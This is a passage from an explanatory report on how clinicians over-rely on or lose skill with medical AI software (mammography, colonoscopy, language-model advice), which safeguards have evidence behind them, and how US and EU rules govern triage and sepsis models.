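Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

These falls overstate the harm compared with reading alone, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every scan and the correct ones may have raised their scores in the middle column. A wrong rating also isn't necessarily a missed cancer, since some of the false suggestions were too high. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than software in clinical use makes, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment provides good evidence that suggestions can sway radiologists, but not a reliable estimate of how often this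 happens in a clinic.

Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without software that sometimes marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with such false marks as unremarkable when reading without the software and 23% when reading with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. There were only 30 readings per group, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

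AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed the software's wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before reading the scan. Adding a heatmap, which colours the areas that influenced the software, cut this to 18%. A heatmap may reveal a mistake by highlighting harmless tissue, but it is less likely to help when the software has flagged nothing.

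Language models pose a harder problem because their advice takes longer to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. Those whose model gave dangerously wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered advice. Training didn't prevent this harm, but the trial can't show whether it reduced it, because every physician had been trained.

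Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In an earlier trial of 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on difficult cases. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, only slightly better than the 74% of those without it. The two trials suggest that physicians struggle to tell when the model is right. They may have the same difficulty with advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from software or a human expert.

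### Overlooking what the software doesn't mark

For triage, the more important error is overlooking a patient because no alert appeared. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the equivalent error in mammography. Ten experienced readers from Britain's screening programme read 60 cases without software, then read the same cases with it at least six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these on their own and 39% with the software.

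Readers did better with the software even when its marks were false. On 14 normal cases where it had marked something, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one such case, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without the software, but only two did with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The software had given its marks in that case scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers.

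Eye-tracking showed that readers looked around slightly less on the missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This drop was small compared with the loss of nearly half their detections. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. In that case, telling readers to search more carefully would only partly solve the problem.

The study was small, and the readings with software always came last. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, as they would have if readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by then. A trial that varied the order would rule out this explanation.

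Software can still help on balance, even if readers rely on it too much. Suppose it fails to mark 20 of 100 cancers. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, readers would find about 14 of those 20 without the software and eight with it, a loss of six. They would still find more cancers overall if its marks led them to more than six extra cancers among the other 80. In another eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists read 150 examinations more accurately with software than without, according to RSNA, although they spent less time on the parts of the breast that it hadn't marked. MASAI's results also suggest that the gains can outweigh the losses in routine screening.

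### Detection in Polish colonoscopies

Relying on software might also affect how clinicians work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can mark likely ones on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and three months after such software was introduced. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

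| | Before the software arrived | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma or cancer found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without the software fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

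The main objection is that the centres' work changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres used the spare capacity to treat people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, stresses that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

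Detection with the software on was also below the earlier 28.4%. Different patients, a faster pace, or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for could have lowered both later figures, and the table can't show which did. The centre with the highest earlier detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as often happens when an unusually high figure returns towards normal. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, though there were too few to rule out a change.

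Even if the fall is real, doctors might have become less vigilant rather than less skilled. A doctor who used the software on Monday may search less thoroughly without it on Tuesday, but regain the old habit after a few weeks. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating".

A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the software is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

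| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors were clearly better or worse after losing the software than before they had it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after its removal, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval excludes a fall as large as the 31% in Poland, though the two studies counted different growths.

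Another difference between the trials is that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the software is removed. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on software that did not improve their detection rate. Mori co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

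### Which safeguards have evidence?

Researchers have tested some ways of protecting clinicians' judgement more thoroughly than others:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Second reader for high-risk scans | Randomised trial (MASAI), as part of a package |
| Reading the scan before seeing the software's advice | Reader experiment, with little protection |
| Second reader who sees the first reader's marks | Reader experiment, with few extra cancers found |
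| Random checks of low-risk scans | Not part of MASAI |
| Planted test cases | Used in experiments to measure reliance, not to reduce it |
| Regular work without the software | Proposed after the Polish study |

In MASAI, a second reader checks only the scans that the software scores as suspicious. This is an efficient way to find more cancers, but cancers that the software misses get only one reader. Those cancers can still be caught because a radiologist reads every scan, whatever its score.

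Seeing the software's output last doesn't guarantee that clinicians will judge independently or be open to correction. Reading the scan first ought to help, because radiologists finish searching before they learn what the software marked. But in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists who had read the scan first still abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 34% of cases, almost the same as the 36% when the advice came first, AuntMinnieEurope reports. The Maastricht physicians, who also saw the software's score last, almost never changed their plans.

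In a stricter version, tested in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. Any scan the software scored above a set threshold then went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. Automation bias couldn't affect the radiologists' search, and the software could still catch some of what they missed. But many hospitals want the software to save the work of a reader, and this arrangement doesn't.

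A second reader who sees the first reader's marks may improve sensitivity only slightly. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check the work of a first reader, which was sometimes a colleague and sometimes software. First readers missed a cancer 52 times. The second readers caught 20 of these but dismissed 13 cancers that had been correctly marked, apparently all by the software. The net gain of seven detections raised sensitivity from 86% to 88%.

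Telling the second readers whether they were checking a person or software raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. They were more willing to overrule software than a colleague, but they did so mainly by removing its false alarms.

Random checks would give a sample of low-scoring scans a second reading, but misses are rare. If half of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's software group came from the roughly 46,600 low-scoring scans, a 5% sample would require 2,330 extra readings and include about two of those cancers, one or both of which might not have been visible. Following every woman for two years measures the miss rate much better, but it is too late to help those whose cancers were missed.

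Cancers that the software misses are rare, but a hospital could add old scans with known cancers of this kind to the daily list and count how many the radiologists find. Experiments by Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues show that such cases can reveal over-reliance with only a few dozen scans per reader. The experiments don't show that adding test cases to routine work would keep radiologists alert, and readers who recognised the tests might behave differently.

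The usual remedy suggested for loss of skill is regular work without the software. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend scheduled practice with it switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits are well worth having. But the Polish doctors were already doing 47% of their examinations without the software when their detection rate fell. If the software caused the fall, regular practice without it didn't prevent the loss. If something else caused the fall, the study gives little reason to prescribe such practice.

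### From scans to waiting patients

A mammogram doesn't change after it is taken, so a second radiologist can read it a day later with little harm to the patient. In triage, a patient in the waiting room may go from stable to shock within two hours. A second opinion there has to come within minutes to prevent harm, and the second nurse may be assessing a patient whose condition has already changed.

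The rule that protected women in MASAI, that a radiologist fully read every low-scoring scan, is also harder to copy. On a ward with an early-warning model, a patient without an alert usually gets only the routine round, and a chatbot user at home may get no human check. MASAI therefore supports using software to decide who gets extra attention, but it does not support letting software decide that a patient gets no attention.

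Random checks may work better in triage, where misses are more common. At the Kaiser hospitals, about 1.3% of the patients whom nurses placed in triage levels 3 to 5 turned out to need a critical intervention. A random sample of 1,000 of these patients would include about 13 who needed one, while 1,000 low-scoring scans would include about one interval cancer. If a second nurse rechecked patients while they were still waiting, the check could help them as well as measure the miss rate.

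Emergency departments would find it harder to count the misses that remain. Swedish researchers could trace the cancers diagnosed in the two years after a normal mammogram. The Kaiser study did not follow patients after they left. To do so, a department would have to link its records to those of other hospitals and the death register.

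## Who must check a triage model, in law and in hospital practice

Many American hospitals use predictive models without testing them on their own patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards software that warns of sepsis as a medical device, yet hospitals used such software for years before the agency authorised an AI sepsis tool. A separate federal rule requires developers to disclose how they tested their models, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union has adopted stricter rules for emergency triage software but postponed them until December 2027.

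### Which software counts as a medical device

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
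3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device. In the FDA's view, a sepsis alarm fails the third and fourth, because it gives a specific output and its recipient has little time to check the reasoning. Software that watches hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration fails all four. The agency's examples of devices also include a program that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger centre. By the same reasoning, a program such as TriageGO, which advises nurses how urgently a new arrival needs care, would seem to be a device.

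The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated support for time-critical decisions as a failure of the third condition. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026), explains that the agency now considers urgency only under the fourth. The FDA also relaxed the third condition, and does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. A program that estimates someone's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore avoid review, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't, because urgency still counts against it under the fourth condition.

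FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington & Burling, finds no fundamental shift. That is correct for sepsis alarms, which were devices under the old guidance and still are.

The FDA treats urgent software differently because of automation bias, which it thinks is more likely when there is no time to consider other information.

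Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption, which covers only advice to health professionals. But the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products, and device status depends on what a maker intends its product to do. It is therefore arguable whether the rules apply to a general chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain.

### How sepsis models spread without review

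Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, when the FDA had published only draft guidance. The FDA issued the final guidance in September 2022, a month after Epic released its second model. According to MedTech Dive, the final guidance made clear that software giving a risk score for a condition should be regulated as a device. MedTech Dive also noted that hospitals were already using sepsis tools the FDA had not reviewed.

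The timing explains how these models spread, but not why hospitals could keep using them after 2022. One reason may be that FDA guidance is not binding, although the law it interprets is. Another may be that nobody thought to ask whether the FDA had cleared Epic's model, because it came with records software hospitals already had.

Prenosis, a Chicago company, instead applied to the FDA for authorisation of its Sepsis ImmunoScore in May 2023 and received it on 2 April 2024. The software uses up to 22 items from a patient's record to place the patient in one of four risk categories. In its order, the FDA (2024) set requirements for later products of the same type, whose makers must notify the agency before selling them.

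Before sale, a manufacturer must test the software on representative patients, using data separate from the training data. It must justify its reference standard, report measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value, and break the results down by site and patient group. It must also show that the intended users can interpret the output safely. After sale, it must regularly assess how well the software performs in real use, look for the causes of any change, and have a procedure for telling users the current figures.

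These requirements would have exposed several of the problems at Michigan much earlier. But they don't set a minimum accuracy, require a trial showing that patients do better, or make each hospital test the software before using it. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report high accuracy for the ImmunoScore in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, but they conclude only that it could improve decisions and outcomes, not that it has.

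The ImmunoScore also has an easier task than an early-warning model. The FDA authorised it only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. It may help a doctor judge how much danger such a patient is in, but it isn't meant to detect sepsis that nobody suspects. At Michigan, the first Epic model was barely better than chance when researchers used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture.

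### The end of federal model cards

The disclosure rule comes from a different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems have had to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including sepsis alerts, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "model cards" cover who paid for the tool, how its developer validated it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health technology, adds that users must be able to open a plain-language description from within the software.

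The office has repealed both duties in a rule called HTI-5. It published the rule on 28 October 2026, and the main provisions take effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. As of early December, the law therefore still requires the model cards for about three more weeks.

The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the repeal, according to Reed Smith's law firm note *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, it argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination, Nonalgorithmic reports. Most commenters opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital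 committees that choose and oversee software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

The critics have the better argument about who needs a description of the training data. A committee deciding whether to install a model needs one, even though a nurse answering an alert does not. The office's argument about other regulators is also weak for models that the FDA has never reviewed. The discrimination rule doesn't ensure that those models are accurate, because a model can be equally inaccurate for everyone.

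A model card contains what the developer chooses to report about its own tests. Epic's customers could look up the sepsis model's accuracy figures before 2021, but those figures were much better than the ones the Michigan researchers found.

### Europe's rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including software that classifies emergency calls or prioritises ambulance dispatch, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The list would cover both the Copenhagen software and a triage adviser for nurses. It does not name early-warning models for wards, but these can also count as high-risk if they are medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale.

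Developers of high-risk systems must test them for accuracy, document the results and monitor the systems in use. Article 14 of the Act also requires developers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under a separate article, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

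Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it, since wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in using AI. A hospital could meet Article 14's requirement on awareness of this bias with a slide in a training course. The requirement that staff have the authority to override the system is more useful, especially if they also have time to do so.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original start dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In autumn 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August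 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A triage program that is also a medical device could arguably fall under either date.

Older models may be exempt for longer. As adopted in 2024, the Act covered high-risk systems already in use only if their design later changed significantly, though those intended for public authorities had until 2030 to comply. EU device law already requires manufacturers of medical software to monitor it and report serious incidents.

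### What hospitals check

In a 2023 survey, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025). Of those hospitals, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic records, but only 61% had evaluated their models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. About a quarter of all American hospitals were therefore using models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

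According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 92% of hospitals with predictive models used them to predict how inpatients would fare. Fewer, 51%, used them for scheduling, where a mistake does less harm.

Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had developed them in-house, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. A small independent hospital that relies on its records vendor is therefore among the least likely to test. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers as calling the results "concerning". Their concern is justified because the sepsis models' accuracy varied widely between health systems.

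The survey is three years old and predates both the model cards and the ImmunoScore's authorisation, so practice may have improved. But a hospital could truthfully report a local evaluation even if it had tested the model only once, before installation.

### If a model's accuracy halves

In the invented hospital from the first section, the early-warning model at Setting A found 180 of 300 seriously ill patients a year. If a change in record-keeping a year after installation cut the model's sensitivity from 60% to 30%, while false alarms stayed the same, it would find 90 patients a year and miss 210. Total alerts would fall only from 1,150 to 1,060, so staff would probably not notice a difference.

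The legal duties depend on where the hospital is and what kind of model it has:

| | Who must notice | Who must hear about it | Who can order it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model authorised under the FDA's sepsis requirements | Manufacturer | Users; the FDA if it may have contributed to serious harm | FDA |
| Unreviewed model in American records software | In practice, the hospital | No clear routine duty | FDA, if it enforces the device rules |
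| High-risk system under the EU's AI Act, once the duties apply | Manufacturer and hospital | Each other, and the national authority if there is a risk | National authority |

The hospital itself can switch off its model in all three cases.

For an authorised sepsis model, the manufacturer's monitoring plan should detect the fall. The FDA requires "regular" assessment but sets no interval. With annual checks, the model could miss about 90 additional patients before anyone noticed, compared with about 22 with quarterly checks. The manufacturer also needs outcome data from the hospital, and treatment prompted by alerts can distort those data.

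Reports of harm are a less reliable safeguard. American hospitals must report deaths to which a device may have contributed, but when the model fails to flag a patient who then dies of sepsis, her death looks much like any other sepsis death. Someone would have to look up her earlier scores and connect them with her death. If the FDA learned of the problem and serious harm or death was reasonably likely, it could order the manufacturer to stop distributing the software and recall it.

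The same powers formally apply to an unreviewed model if the software is legally a device, but there is no FDA-reviewed monitoring plan for it. The model card would not have solved this, because it describes how a developer intends to monitor a model and doesn't have to include a recent collapse in accuracy at one hospital. After 28 December, developers won't have to provide even that description.

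The AI Act gives the hospital a more explicit role. Once the Act's duties apply, a hospital must monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the national authority. The manufacturer must then correct, disable or withdraw the system, and the authority can order it to do so. But these steps also depend on somebody noticing a problem, and the Act doesn't specify how many unflagged patients a hospital should review.

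### Should the duties be stricter?

The history of the Epic model is a strong argument for more outside checking. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before the first independent test, and competition did not correct the problem quickly.

Small hospitals also can't solve the problem by testing more, because they see too few seriously ill patients. One with a tenth as many patients as the invented hospital would see only seven or eight who were seriously ill every three months. At its original sensitivity of 60%, the model would find two or fewer of seven such patients about one time in ten by chance. After its sensitivity fell to 30%, it would find about two on average. The hospital therefore couldn't reliably tell from one quarter's figures whether the model had failed, and waiting for a year's worth would leave more patients at risk.

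A vendor could combine data from many small hospitals and detect a general failure much sooner than any one of them could alone. It might still overlook a failure at a single hospital, such as a laboratory feed that stopped working. This is a reason to require the vendor to compare hospitals and each hospital to check its own data and a sample of the emergencies the model missed there.

Opponents of stricter rules point to the cost. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so dropping the model cards alone must save less. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also argues that lower barriers will bring in more developers and give hospitals more choice. Review takes time as well. Authorisation of the ImmunoScore took nearly 11 months, and a developer facing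 a similar wait for each major update might leave a flawed model in place.

A strict accuracy requirement could also keep out software that helps. In Cleveland, patients received antibiotics sooner with the first Epic model, probably in part because a pharmacist responded to each alert. A regulator looking only at the 2021 Michigan results might have banned that model. Hospitals without a model also miss patients, as the Kaiser triage figures show, and nobody requires them to count those misses.

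These objections are stronger against requiring a minimum accuracy than against requiring that accuracy be measured and disclosed. The Cleveland hospital could have kept its alerts under a disclosure requirement, and Michigan's committee would have had independent figures before it chose a threshold. Measurement and disclosure would cost money, but each hospital now has to produce the same information itself or go without it.

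Hospitals can ask for some of this information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the 31 model-card items when they buy a model and again with every update. A large health system may have the bargaining power to insist, but a rural hospital that gets its model with its records software probably does not. The rural hospital is also less likely to have staff who can test the model.
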